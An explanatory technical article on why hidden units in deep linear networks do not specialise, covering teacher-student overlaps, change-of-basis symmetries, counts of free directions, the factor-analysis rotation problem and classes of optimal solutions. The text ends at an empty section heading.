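# Why deep linear networks do not specialise their hidden units

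## What does it mean for a hidden unit to specialise?

A deep linear network is a neural network that only multiplies its input by several matrices in a row. Theorists use it as a simplified model of the networks used in practice, which also apply a nonlinear function between multiplications. Both kinds of network have hidden units, the intermediate quantities that a network computes between input and output. In some nonlinear networks, training leaves each hidden unit matched to one identifiable piece of the task. Researchers call this specialisation, and several hold that it does not happen in deep linear networks. The word has at least three meanings in the literature, and the claim is easier to defend under some than others.

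### Networks with and without a nonlinear function

The input to a network is a list of numbers, the vector $x$. A hidden unit multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights form a vector $w$ of the same length as $x$, so the sum is the inner product $w \cdot x$. The layer's weight matrix $W_1$ has each unit's weight vector as a row, and the product $W_1 x$ contains all the units' sums. The entry of $W_1$ in row $j$ and column $k$ is the strength of the connection from input $k$ to unit $j$. A second matrix $W_2$ turns the hidden activity into the output, and its column $j$ contains the outgoing weights of unit $j$.

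Practical networks put each sum through a nonlinear function before passing it on. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit usually adds a constant first, its bias $b$, so its activity is $\max(0, w \cdot x + b)$. This activity is zero for every input on one side of a flat boundary and grows in proportion to distance from the boundary on the other side.

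Without the nonlinear function, a network of $L$ layers computes

$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x.$$

A product of matrices is itself a matrix, so one matrix could replace all the layers of a deep linear network. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) describes these networks as no more expressive than ordinary linear systems.

Depth does change how a linear network trains. Suppose the task is to multiply a number by 1, and we train by gradient descent, which repeatedly pushes each weight in the direction that lowers the error. With one weight $w$, the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, and the push on a weight that starts near zero is about 1. With two weights in a row, the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 w_1 - 1)^2$, and the push on $w_1$ is $(1 - w_2 w_1)\,w_2$. If both weights start at 0.01, that push is about 0.01, a hundred times weaker, so the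 error barely changes for a long while. As the weights grow, each strengthens the push on the other, and the error then falls quickly.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found this pattern of long plateaus and rapid drops in deep linear networks generally, matched it to simulations of nonlinear networks, and derived exact formulas for it. Deep linear networks are still studied mainly because they combine this resemblance to nonlinear networks with exact solutions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, include them among the solvable settings they expect a theory to build on, because the output is linear in $x$ but highly nonlinear in the weights. They list several behaviours that deep linear networks share with ordinary deep learning, including sharp transitions during training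 and a strong dependence on the starting weights.

A deep linear network also has a hidden representation to study. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) points out that although one matrix could compute the same function, the network still computes in stages, and the intermediate result $h = W_1 x$ can be measured and compared across networks. However, one layer cannot build logic on top of another. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) identifies this as the limit on the model's similarity to deep learning, since in nonlinear networks early computations can make later mechanisms useful.

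### Subspaces and bases on graph paper

The argument about specialisation uses a few terms from linear algebra. The span of a set of arrows drawn from the origin is the set of points one can reach by stretching, flipping and adding them. On a sheet of graph paper, the arrows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ span the whole sheet. The single arrow $(1,1)$ spans only the diagonal line through the origin. Lines and planes through the origin, and their higher-dimensional counterparts, are called subspaces.

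A basis of a subspace is a smallest set of arrows that spans it. The arrows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are a basis of the sheet, and the point $(3,1)$ is three times the first plus the second. The arrows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are also a basis, and in that basis the same point is twice the first plus the second, so its coordinates change although the point does not move. Any two arrows that do not lie on one line form a basis, so the sheet has infinitely many bases.

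If we shrink $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ to length one, the coordinates of the point become about 2.83 and 1.41, and the usual formula still gives its distance from the origin as $\sqrt{10}$. A matrix that swaps one set of perpendicular, unit-length axes for another is called orthogonal. It preserves all lengths and angles, so it can only rotate or reflect.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ maps the whole plane onto one line, so its rank is 1. A product of matrices never has a higher rank than any of its factors. A hidden layer with fewer units than both the input and the output therefore rules out some linear maps, so depth can make a linear network less expressive.

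In a network, the arrows are the weight vectors of the hidden units. Suppose the input has three entries and the two hidden units are linear, with weight vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The layer keeps the first two entries and discards the third. Units with weight vectors $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,-1,0)$ keep the same information, but they output the sum and difference of the first two entries instead of the entries themselves.

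### Teachers, students and overlaps

To tell whether a hidden unit has matched a piece of the task, we have to know what the pieces are, and for photographs nobody does. Physicists and theorists therefore use a teacher-student setup, in which one network, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, trains on those labels. The teacher's hidden units are then the pieces. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019), the teacher has $M$ hidden units and the student has $K$, which may be larger than $M$. Goldt and colleagues tested ReLU, linear and sigmoidal hidden units. A sigmoidal unit passes its sum through an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends.

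We compare the student and teacher networks using overlaps between units. The overlap of two units is the inner product of their weight vectors, up to a scaling by the input size. The matrix $R$ holds the overlap of every student unit with every teacher unit. The matrix $Q_{ss}$ holds the overlaps of student units with one another, and its diagonal gives the squared lengths of their weight vectors, up to the same scaling.

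Much of this work uses a simplified two-layer network called the soft committee machine. Its output weights are all fixed at the same value, so only the first layer trains. Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr explain in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* that the name "soft" refers to hidden units with continuous values, whereas those in the older "hard" committee machine could take only two. Because the output weights are equal, two units can differ only in their incoming weights, so the overlaps capture every difference that matters.

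Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, worked out what happens in such a machine with sigmoidal units. In their main example the student and the teacher have three hidden units each, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and of length one. The student starts from small random weights and soon reaches a plateau on which its units are hardly distinguishable. For slow learning the theory puts every student-teacher overlap there at $1/\sqrt{15}$, about 0.26. This state is unstable. The tiny differences in the starting weights grow, each student unit moves towards one teacher unit and away from the other two, and the error falls to zero:

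$$R_{\text{plateau}} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.26 & 0.26 & 0.26 \\ 0.26 & 0.26 & 0.26 \\ 0.26 & 0.26 & 0.26 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad R_{\text{end}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The random initialisation determines which student unit matches which teacher unit, so the ones in the matrix may appear in any order, as long as each row and each column has exactly one.

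### Three senses of the word

Saad and Solla describe *alignment*, in which the weights of a student unit come to match those of one teacher unit. From here on, "specialise" has this meaning unless stated otherwise. Authors differ in how close a match they require. Biehl and colleagues write $R$ for a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and $S$ for its overlap with each of the others, and call the student specialised as soon as $R$ exceeds $S$. They found that with two hidden units, specialisation sets in gradually once the training set passes a critical size, while with three or more it appears abruptly as the training set grows.

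Tian (2020), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, sets a stricter test, which applies one unit at a time. Two units are $\epsilon$-aligned if the angle $\theta$ between their weight vectors and the gap between their biases $b$ and $b'$ are both small:

$$\sin\theta \le \epsilon, \qquad |b - b'| \le \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the vectors may be up to about 6 degrees apart, and with $\epsilon = 0$ their directions must match exactly. The test doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, whereas a student unit can increase its overlap with a teacher unit just by growing longer. Taken literally, the test also passes two vectors that point in exactly opposite directions, since the sine of 180 degrees is zero. Several student units may align with the same teacher unit, and some may align with none.

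Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the word in a different sense in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*. For them, a network specialises when one unit accounts for all of a feature's variance and the other units stay inactive. Their simplest case is a linear network with two hidden units and one output, trained to reproduce a single weighted sum of its inputs. This network has specialised if one unit produces the whole sum and the other produces nothing, but not if each contributes half.

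Jarvis and colleagues credit this definition to the statistical physics literature, and to Goldt and colleagues in particular, but it is not equivalent to alignment. In one of Goldt and colleagues' experiments, a sigmoidal student with five hidden units trained both of its layers on a teacher with two. Two student units aligned with one teacher unit and three with the other, and all five stayed active, so neither teacher unit had a sole carrier. A sole carrier can also exist without alignment. For example, a linear soft committee machine with weight vectors $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ gives the same output on every input as a linear teacher with weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The first student unit produces all of the student's output, but it overlaps equally with both teacher units.

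In the remaining sense, *selectivity*, a unit responds only to one cluster of inputs, one concept or one subtask. Jarvis and colleagues distinguish it from their own sense and associate it with research on modular networks. Most people probably have selectivity in mind when they hear of a "cat neuron". It is a property of a unit's activity across a dataset, so one can test for it without a teacher, and a student unit can align perfectly with a teacher unit without being selective. For example, on symmetric random inputs, a ReLU teacher unit with zero bias is active for half of all inputs. A student unit that copies it exactly is active for the same half, which need not correspond to any concept. Selectivity is a strict condition for a linear unit, which outputs zero only for inputs perpendicular to its weight vector, so every input outside its group must be perpendicular to that vector.

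### The claim about linear networks

Tian's paper is mostly about ReLU networks. His first theorem gives conditions under which some student unit must align exactly with a given teacher unit. In a note after the theorem, he writes that specialisation does not happen in deep linear models because the "linear subspace spanned by intermediate layer can be represented by different sets of bases". He makes this claim in one sentence, without a proof or a citation.

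If the teacher's hidden units output the two coordinates of a point on graph paper, and the student's output the sum and difference of those coordinates, the student has lost no information. Its next layer can recover whatever the teacher's next layer uses. The labels are the same with either pair of units, so they contain no evidence about which pair the teacher has.

Physicists had already concluded that linear networks do not specialise. Goldt and colleagues say that these networks lack a specialisation transition, the change from equal to unequal overlaps that Biehl and colleagues studied, citing a 2018 analysis of committee machines by Aubin and colleagues. A later review, *Neural networks* (2023), states that specialisation requires nonlinear hidden units, and that with too little data even a nonlinear committee machine behaves like a linear model.

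If the sigmoidal units in Saad and Solla's soft committee machine are replaced with linear ones, each network's output depends only on the sum of its weight vectors, as Goldt and colleagues observe of linear networks with a single output. Three identical student units, each with a third of the teacher's summed weight vector, then reproduce the teacher perfectly. The undifferentiated state that delays learning in a sigmoidal student is already a solution for a linear one, so no remaining error pushes the units apart.

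The fact that a subspace has many bases is a good reason to expect no specialisation, but it does not establish Tian's claim that specialisation "does not happen". That claim is about trained networks, and each trained network has settled on one particular set of weight vectors out of the infinitely many that would do. The task does not determine which set, but the starting weights and the training procedure might. Jarvis and colleagues report linear networks in which they do, with one unit left as the sole carrier.

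## Why can a linear hidden layer be rewritten in another basis at no cost?

The output of a two-layer linear network depends on its weight matrices only through their product $W_2 W_1$, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. We can make new pairs from an old one with an invertible matrix $Q$, a square matrix whose effect another matrix, $Q^{-1}$, reverses. For a hidden layer of $n$ units, $Q$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The product $Q^{-1}Q$ is the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged, so inserting it between the layers has no effect:

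$$W_2 W_1 = W_2 (Q^{-1} Q) W_1 = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1).$$

Regrouping the factors gives a network with weight matrices $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$. It has the same output as the original on every input, and so the same error on any dataset. Each row of $QW_1$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $W_1$, so each new hidden unit mixes the old ones, and the hidden activity changes from $h$ to $Qh$. The new outgoing weights reverse the mixing.

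Baldi and Hornik (1989) made this observation at the start of their analysis of linear networks in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*. They concluded that only the product of the two matrices can be unique. The change of basis also works if the hidden layer has a bias and computes $W_1x + b$, as long as we multiply $b$ by $Q$ too. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) gives this rule for every hidden layer of a network.

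### A student turned by 45 degrees

Take a teacher with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Its hidden units copy the two inputs, and its output layer multiplies them by 3 and by 1:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now choose the $Q$ that rotates the plane by 45 degrees. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged), so the student's weights are

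$$QW_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2Q^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On the input $(1,2)$, the teacher's hidden activity is $(1,2)$ and its output is $(3,2)$. The student's hidden activity is about $(-0.71,\ 2.12)$. Its first output is $(3 \times -0.71 + 3 \times 2.12)/\sqrt2 = 3$ and its second is $(0.71 + 2.12)/\sqrt2 = 2$, the same as the teacher's. The two networks agree on every other input too, because each network's weight matrices multiply to the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1.

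The overlaps between student units (rows) and teacher units (columns) are

$$R \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each student unit overlaps with both teacher units by the same magnitude. Tian's alignment test uses the sine of the angle between a student unit and a teacher unit. Here every angle is 45 or 135 degrees, so the sine is always 0.71, and no pair passes unless we set the tolerance $\epsilon$ that high. None of the student's units is specialised, even though the student has zero error.

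The error is also zero at any other angle. A student rotated by an angle $\varphi$ has overlaps of size $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$ with the teacher's units, so at $\varphi = 0$ each student unit matches one teacher unit. A linear student can therefore be specialised, and we can rotate it gradually from that state to the 45-degree state while keeping the error at zero.

$Q$ need not be a rotation. If its rows are $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$, the student units have those rows as their weight vectors, and the new output matrix has rows $(3,-3)$ and $(0,1)$. On the input $(1,2)$, the hidden activity is $(3,2)$ and the output is $(3,2)$, as before. The second student unit matches a teacher unit exactly, while the first overlaps equally with both teacher units.

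### Deeper networks

In a network with more layers, each hidden layer has its own free matrix. With three weight matrices,

$$W_3W_2W_1 = (W_3Q_2^{-1})(Q_2W_2Q_1^{-1})(Q_1W_1).$$

Changing the basis of either hidden layer changes the middle matrix, so the strength of a connection between two hidden units depends on both bases. If $W_2$ is square and invertible, we can set $Q_1 = I$ and $Q_2 = W_2^{-1}$. The three matrices then become $W_3W_2$, $I$ and $W_1$, so the middle matrix copies its input and the last one applies both $W_2$ and $W_3$. The input-output map therefore does not determine which layer or which unit performs each part of the computation.

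Wendin and Altafini use these changes of basis to prove that a network that fits its data perfectly is never an isolated solution, because a $Q$ close to the identity always gives another solution nearby. They also prove that the set of these solutions is unbounded, because $Q$ can be as large as we like. For example, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a thousand and divide its outgoing weights by a thousand.

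### Counting the free directions

For a layer of $n$ units, $Q$ has $n^2$ entries. These can all vary independently, because a small enough change to an invertible matrix leaves it invertible. *Noether* (2021) reaches the same count from tiny changes of basis, $Q = I + \eta A$, where $\eta$ is close to zero and $A$ can be any $n \times n$ matrix.

We can check the count on the 45-degree example. The network has eight weights, and the four entries of the product $W_2W_1$ must stay fixed, which leaves $8 - 4 = 4 = 2^2$ free directions. Two of them rescale the units, one adds a multiple of the second unit's weight vector to the first unit's, and one does the reverse. Rotation is a combination of these and accounts for one free direction, the angle. For $n$ units, rotations account for $n(n-1)/2$ of the $n^2$ free directions.

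For networks in which every layer has width $d$, *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (2025) computes the free directions from one $d \times d$ matrix per hidden layer. For example, ten full-rank $100 \times 100$ weight matrices contain 100,000 weights. The nine hidden layers between these matrices account for 90,000 free directions, which leaves only 10,000 to determine the output.

Wendin and Altafini give the sum of the squared hidden widths as a lower limit on the number of free directions. This limit is too high when a hidden layer is wider than both the input and the output. A network with one input, two hidden units and one output has four weights and one equation to satisfy, so it has three free directions, not four. The squared width overcounts because different choices of $Q$ can give the same weights. For example, if one of the two units has zero weights on both sides,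 rescaling it has no effect.

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, derive a formula for how many independent ways the product can change as the weights change. Subtracting that number from the number of weights gives the correct count. For a two-layer network with $d$ inputs, $n$ hidden units, $c$ outputs and weight matrices of full rank, where $W_1$ has rank $r_1$ and $W_2$ has rank $r_2$, it comes to

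$$r_1r_2 + (n-r_2)\,d + (n-r_1)\,c.$$

When the layer is no wider than the input or the output, $r_1 = r_2 = n$ and the formula reduces to $n^2$. For the network with one input, two hidden units and one output, it gives $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$.

Trager and colleagues also worked out when a continuous path of equally good networks joins any two solutions. In the 45-degree example, the solutions form two separate pieces, according to whether $Q$ includes a reflection. The teacher and the turned student lie in the same piece, but a student with the teacher's units swapped lies in the other, so it can't be reached from the teacher by gradual change at zero error. Adding one hidden unit is enough to join the pieces.

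### What the input-output map fixes

We write $M$ for the product $W_2W_1$ and $r$ for the rank of $M$. The rows of $W_1$ are the weight vectors of the hidden units, and each row of $M$ is a weighted sum of them. The span of these weight vectors, which we call the subspace that the layer reads, therefore contains every row of $M$. It has at least $r$ dimensions, so the layer needs at least $r$ units.

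If the layer has exactly $r$ units, the rows of $W_1$ must form a basis of the row space of $M$. Any two solutions $(W_1, W_2)$ and $(W_1', W_2')$ then differ only by a change of basis. The rows of $W_1$ and $W_1'$ are two bases of the same subspace, so $W_1' = QW_1$ for exactly one invertible $Q$. Both networks compute $M$, so $W_2'QW_1 = W_2W_1$. Because the rows of $W_1$ are independent, we can cancel $W_1$ on the right, which leaves $W_2' = W_2Q^{-1}$.

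Suppose we add a third input to the 45-degree example, and the teacher ignores it. If a two-unit student reproduces the teacher, both its hidden weight vectors must lie in the plane of the first two inputs, so it ignores the third input too. Any two linearly independent vectors in that plane will do. Tian's explanation, that one subspace has many bases, fits this case exactly.

A layer with more than $r$ units can also carry information that the output ignores. Consider a student with three hidden units and the weights

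$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & -3 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On the input $(1,2,5)$, the network's hidden activity is $(6,7,5)$ and its output is $(18-15,\ 7-5) = (3,2)$, the same as the teacher's. All three hidden units respond to the third input, but the outgoing weights cancel its effect on the output. Someone who recorded only the hidden units could easily conclude that the network uses the third input.

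Braun and colleagues point out that a change of basis cannot always turn one solution into another, because multiplying a weight matrix by an invertible $Q$ never changes its rank. In the three-input example, one student might use a third unit for the ignored input, while another might leave its third unit unused. The first student's $W_1$ has rank 3 and the second's has rank 2, so no $Q$ turns one into the other.

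They also separate out input directions that never occur in the training data. If every training input lies on the diagonal through $(1,1)$, we learn from the labels only that $M$ sends $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$. The teacher's matrix does this, but so does the matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so the data do not determine the map, let alone its factors.

Tian assumes that each layer of the student has at least as many units as the same layer of the teacher, so the student can be wider. A linear student may then read more than the teacher, or less if the teacher has more units than the rank of $M$.

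### Networks with a single output

With one output, $M$ has a single row, so its rank is at most one. As in the linear soft committee machine, the units' weight vectors $w_j$ matter only through their sum, here weighted by the outgoing weights $v_j$:

$$\sum_j v_j\,(w_j \cdot x) = u \cdot x, \qquad u = \sum_j v_jw_j.$$

A linear teacher with fifty hidden units therefore gives the same labels as a teacher with one unit whose weight vector is $u$, so any amount of data fits both equally well. This means the labels don't determine how many hidden units the teacher has, let alone which student unit should match which teacher unit.

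The student's weight vectors may not even span the same subspace as the teacher's. For example, a teacher with three-dimensional inputs might have weight vectors $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and outgoing weights 3 and 1, so that $u = (3,1,0)$. A student with weight vectors $(3,1,1)$ and $(0,0,1)$ and outgoing weights 1 and $-1$ has the same $u$. Each network's weight vectors span a plane, but the two planes share only the line along $u$. On the inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$, the teacher's hidden activity is $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$, while the student's is $(3,0)$ both times. No change of basis can convert one hidden layer into the other, because the teacher's distinguishes these inputs and the student's does not.

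The formula from Trager and colleagues shows how large this extra freedom is. With one output, $d$ inputs and $n \le d$ hidden units, there are $(n-1)d + n$ free directions. The teacher and student just described have $3 + 2 = 5$. Changes of basis account for four of these, and the fifth tilts the plane about the line along $u$. With ten hidden units and 100 inputs, there are 910 free directions, of which 100 are changes of basis and 810 change the subspace.

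The linear soft committee machine, which has a single output, thus fails to specialise for a more basic reason than the one in Tian's remark. His remark holds when the hidden width equals the rank of $M$. In wider layers, the span of the student's hidden weights must still contain the rows of $M$, but it need not contain the other directions spanned by the teacher's weights. This correction strengthens his conclusion, because a student that need not recover the teacher's subspace is even less constrained to recover the teacher's units.

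### The rotation problem in factor analysis

Psychologists met the same difficulty long before anyone trained a deep linear network. Factor analysis tries to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities, the factors. Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, write the model as

$$X = \Lambda f + U + \mu,$$

where $X$ lists a person's test scores, $f$ the person's factors, $U$ the errors and $\mu$ the average scores. The entries of $\Lambda$, the loadings, state how strongly each test depends on each factor. They have the role of $W_2$ in a linear network, and the factors have the role of the hidden activity. For any invertible matrix $A$, the loadings $\Lambda A$ and the factors $A^{-1}f$ predict the same scores.

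Anderson and Rubin call this a fundamental indeterminacy. The columns of $\Lambda$ span a subspace, the factor space, and changing $A$ changes only the axes used to describe it. We can reduce the freedom by requiring the factors to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which many psychologists found natural for separate abilities. $A$ must then be orthogonal, and psychologists called the remaining freedom the problem of rotation. Removing it requires $m(m-1)/2$ further conditions for $m$ factors, which is also the number of independent rotations of a hidden layer with $m$ units.

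Anderson and Rubin's argument assumes either that the factors follow a normal distribution or that the analyst uses only averages, variances and correlations. A linear network needs neither assumption, because the two sets of weights compute the same function and so no property of the inputs can distinguish them.

Because the scores did not determine the choice of axes, psychologists added another criterion. Louis Thurstone's was simple structure, which means choosing axes that make many of the loadings zero. Analysts first searched for such axes by drawing graphs and adjusting them step by step. After many failed attempts to find a calculation that could replace the graphs, Thurstone proposed one in *An analytical method for simple structure* (1954).

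In the 45-degree example, the simple-structure criterion would favour the output matrix with two zeros over the rotated one, which has none. That choice is correct if the teacher's units copy the inputs, but not if the rotated network generated the labels. The criterion relies on an assumption about the factors that the fit to the data cannot confirm.

Anderson and Rubin also mention the view that abilities and loadings are never negative, but they don't pursue it. In the 45-degree example, banning negative weights in both layers would allow only reordering or positive rescaling of the teacher's units. Because $W_1$ is the identity here, neither $Q$ nor $Q^{-1}$ could have negative entries, which for a $2 \times 2$ matrix is possible only if each row and column of $Q$ has a single nonzero entry. Restricting the weights can therefore single out a basis even when the map $M$ alone does not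 determine one.

### Linear autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, usually through a hidden layer with fewer units than the input has entries. A layer that narrow has to keep the most useful part of the data and drop the rest. Baldi and Hornik described what the best linear autoencoder keeps in terms of principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the data. The first is the direction along which the data vary most, the second is the one with the most remaining variance, and so on.

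Let $p$ be the number of hidden units, and let the columns of a matrix $U_p$ be the first $p$ of these directions, with length one. If the variances along the directions are all different and none is zero, the best solutions are

$$W_1 = QU_p^{\top}, \qquad W_2 = U_pQ^{-1},$$

for any invertible $p \times p$ matrix $Q$, where $U_p^{\top}$ is the transpose of $U_p$. The product $U_pU_p^{\top}$ projects each input onto the subspace of the first $p$ directions. This map is unique and its rank equals the hidden width, so the subspace is fixed and the basis is free. Only for special choices, such as $Q = I$, do the hidden units output the principal components themselves.

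Suppose the data have three uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and variances of 9, 4 and 1, and the autoencoder has two hidden units. Every best solution keeps the first two coordinates and loses the third, so the average squared error is 1. If the units output the two coordinates separately, their variances are 9 and 4. If we rotate these outputs by 45 degrees, each unit has a variance of 6.5, and the reconstruction is just as good.

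Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, describe the failure to recover individual components as well known, and they study weight penalties that remove the ambiguity. An ordinary linear autoencoder's training objective doesn't require each hidden unit to represent one component. Once the network has found the subspace, though, a standard matrix decomposition of the hidden activity recovers the components.

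Baldi and Hornik expected that gradient descent would usually end at a $Q$ that looks random. They gave this as the main reason why earlier simulations had not revealed the link with principal components, and why the hidden units had seemed to contribute equally.

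## What does the task fix about a linear hidden layer?

A change of basis can rotate, stretch or shear the hidden activity of a linear network without changing its output. Rotations preserve how similar the hidden activity is for any two inputs, but stretching and shearing can change it. A further condition that allowed only rotations would therefore fix these similarities, while still leaving the weights of each unit arbitrary.

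Braun and colleagues found two such conditions when they classified all the optimal solutions of a two-layer linear network. They compare hidden layers by the similarity matrix, the table of inner products between the hidden activities of every pair of inputs. If the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, the columns of $H = W_1X$ are the hidden activities and the similarity matrix is $H^\top H$. An orthogonal matrix $R_o$ has no effect on it, because $R_o^\top R_o = I$:

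$$(R_oH)^\top(R_oH) = H^\top R_o^\top R_o H = H^\top H.$$

### Relevant, irrelevant and unobserved inputs

The classification applies when the loss is squared error and the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. A network with such a layer can represent every linear map from input to output, so the best network gives the same outputs on the training data as ordinary linear regression. The classification does not cover autoencoders whose hidden layer is narrower than their input.

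When several matrices fit the data equally well, we take the one with the smallest sum of squared entries and call it $M$. Its singular value decomposition is

$$M = USV^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. $S$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the singular values, all positive. $M$ takes the input's component along each column of $V$, multiplies it by the matching singular value, and sends the result along the matching column of $U$. For the matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 1 from the 45-degree example, the directions are the coordinate axes and the singular values are 3 and 1.

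We can add two more inputs to that task. The third varies across the training data but has no effect on the labels, and the fourth is zero in every training example. Braun and colleagues call the first two directions relevant, the third irrelevant and the fourth unobserved. In general, the relevant directions are the span of the columns of $V$, the irrelevant ones are the rest of the span of the training inputs, and the unobserved ones are perpendicular to every training input.

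The hidden layer must preserve the relevant directions. It may also carry irrelevant ones, as the three-unit student with hidden activity $(6,7,5)$ did, but only if it has spare units to cancel them. A two-unit layer has none, because it needs both units for the relevant directions. Weights from the unobserved input can take any value, because they don't affect the training error.

Braun and colleagues express the need for spare units as a count. The hidden activity for relevant inputs occupies a subspace, and at least as many irrelevant dimensions must reach outside this subspace as reach inside it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one irrelevant direction falls entirely inside the subspace and another entirely outside, the counts match, but nothing cancels the first. The safe condition is that some linear map can still read the correct outputs from the hidden activity.

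### Four classes of optimal solution

The four classes differ in what they minimise once the training error is as low as possible. Below, $\lVert A\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix $A$, and $\sqrt S$ contains the square roots of the singular values. $Q$ has one row per hidden unit and one column per relevant direction, and its columns are linearly independent. If there are as many hidden units as relevant directions, $Q$ is the invertible matrix of a change of basis. $R_o$ has the same shape as $Q$, with perpendicular columns of length one. $P_i$ keeps only the irrelevant part of an input, and $\Gamma$ is any matrix that leaves the outputs readable.

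| Class | Also minimises | Hidden activity $H$ | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | $Q\sqrt S\,V^\top X + \Gamma P_iX$ | depends on $Q$ and $\Gamma$ |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | $Q\sqrt S\,V^\top X + \Gamma P_iX$ | depends on $Q$ and $\Gamma$ |
| Minimum representation-norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | $R_o\sqrt{\tilde S}\,\tilde V^\top$ | $\tilde V\tilde S\tilde V^\top$ |
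| Minimum weight-norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | $R_o\sqrt S\,V^\top X$ | $X^\top VSV^\top X$ |

The matrices with tildes come from the singular value decomposition of the optimal outputs, $MX = \tilde U\tilde S\tilde V^\top$.

A least-squares solution computes exactly $M$, so its output does not depend on unobserved input directions, whereas a general solution's output may. The two classes have the same formula for $H$ because the training inputs have no component in those directions. In both, the similarity matrix differs between solutions, and Braun and colleagues call such hidden layers task-agnostic.

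In the two minimum-norm classes, $H$ can vary only through $R_o$, which cancels in the similarity matrix. The training data alone therefore determine the matrix, and Braun and colleagues call these layers task-specific. The term applies to the layer as a whole and does not imply that any unit has specialised.

The two minimum-norm classes coincide when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but otherwise they can differ. For example, suppose $M$ again has diagonal entries 3 and 1, and the training inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$. The outputs are $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, which have equal length. In a minimum representation-norm solution, the hidden activities also have equal length, with a squared length of 3 for each input. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the squared lengths are 3 and 9 because the second input is longer.

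### An elephant in the hidden layer

To show how much freedom the general and least-squares classes allow, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items, such as a pea, arranged in a binary tree. Each item's input is a random vector. Its target has one entry for each of the tree's 31 nodes, set to 1 if the item belongs under that node. The network has 16 hidden units, so their activity on the 16 items forms a 16-by-16 grid. Braun and colleagues found an optimal solution in which this grid is a picture of an elephant. The similarity matrix has clear structure, but that structure comes from the picture rather than the tree.

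The algebra behind it is short. Sixteen random inputs of length 16 are almost surely independent, so $X$ is invertible. For any invertible grid $H$ we can set

$$W_1 = HX^{-1}, \qquad W_2 = (MX)H^{-1},$$

and the network produces the hidden activity $H$ and the correct outputs. In practice, Braun and colleagues started from approximate versions of these formulas and used gradient descent to remove the remaining error. Each item has a node of its own at the bottom of the tree, so the 16 targets are independent and every input direction is relevant. The elephant therefore comes entirely from a change of basis, without any help from ignored inputs.

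We can do the same in a small network. For diagonal $M$ with entries 3 and 1, take hidden weight vectors $(1,1)$ and $(0,\,0.1)$, and an output matrix with rows $(3,-30)$ and $(0,10)$. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ then produce hidden activity $(1,0)$ and $(1,\,0.1)$, which are less than 6 degrees apart. The outputs are still $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are perpendicular. Someone who looked only at the hidden layer would wrongly conclude that the network hardly distinguishes the two inputs.

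### Why small weights leave only rotations

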